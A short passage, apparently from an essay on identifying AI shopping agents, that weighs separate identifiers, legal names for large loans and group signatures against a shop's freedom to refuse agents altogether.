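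For an ordinary purchase, separate identifiers seem the best compromise, because the shop can deal with a returning troublemaker on its own and needs the provider only for wider investigations. Reading a public page rarely justifies requiring even that. A large loan may justify requiring a legal name from the start, since the lender must be able to find the borrower.

None of these techniques would force a shop to admit agents. A group signature could hide whether an agent came from Perplexity or Meta, which would make it harder for Amazon to single out one competitor, but Amazon could still refuse all agents.
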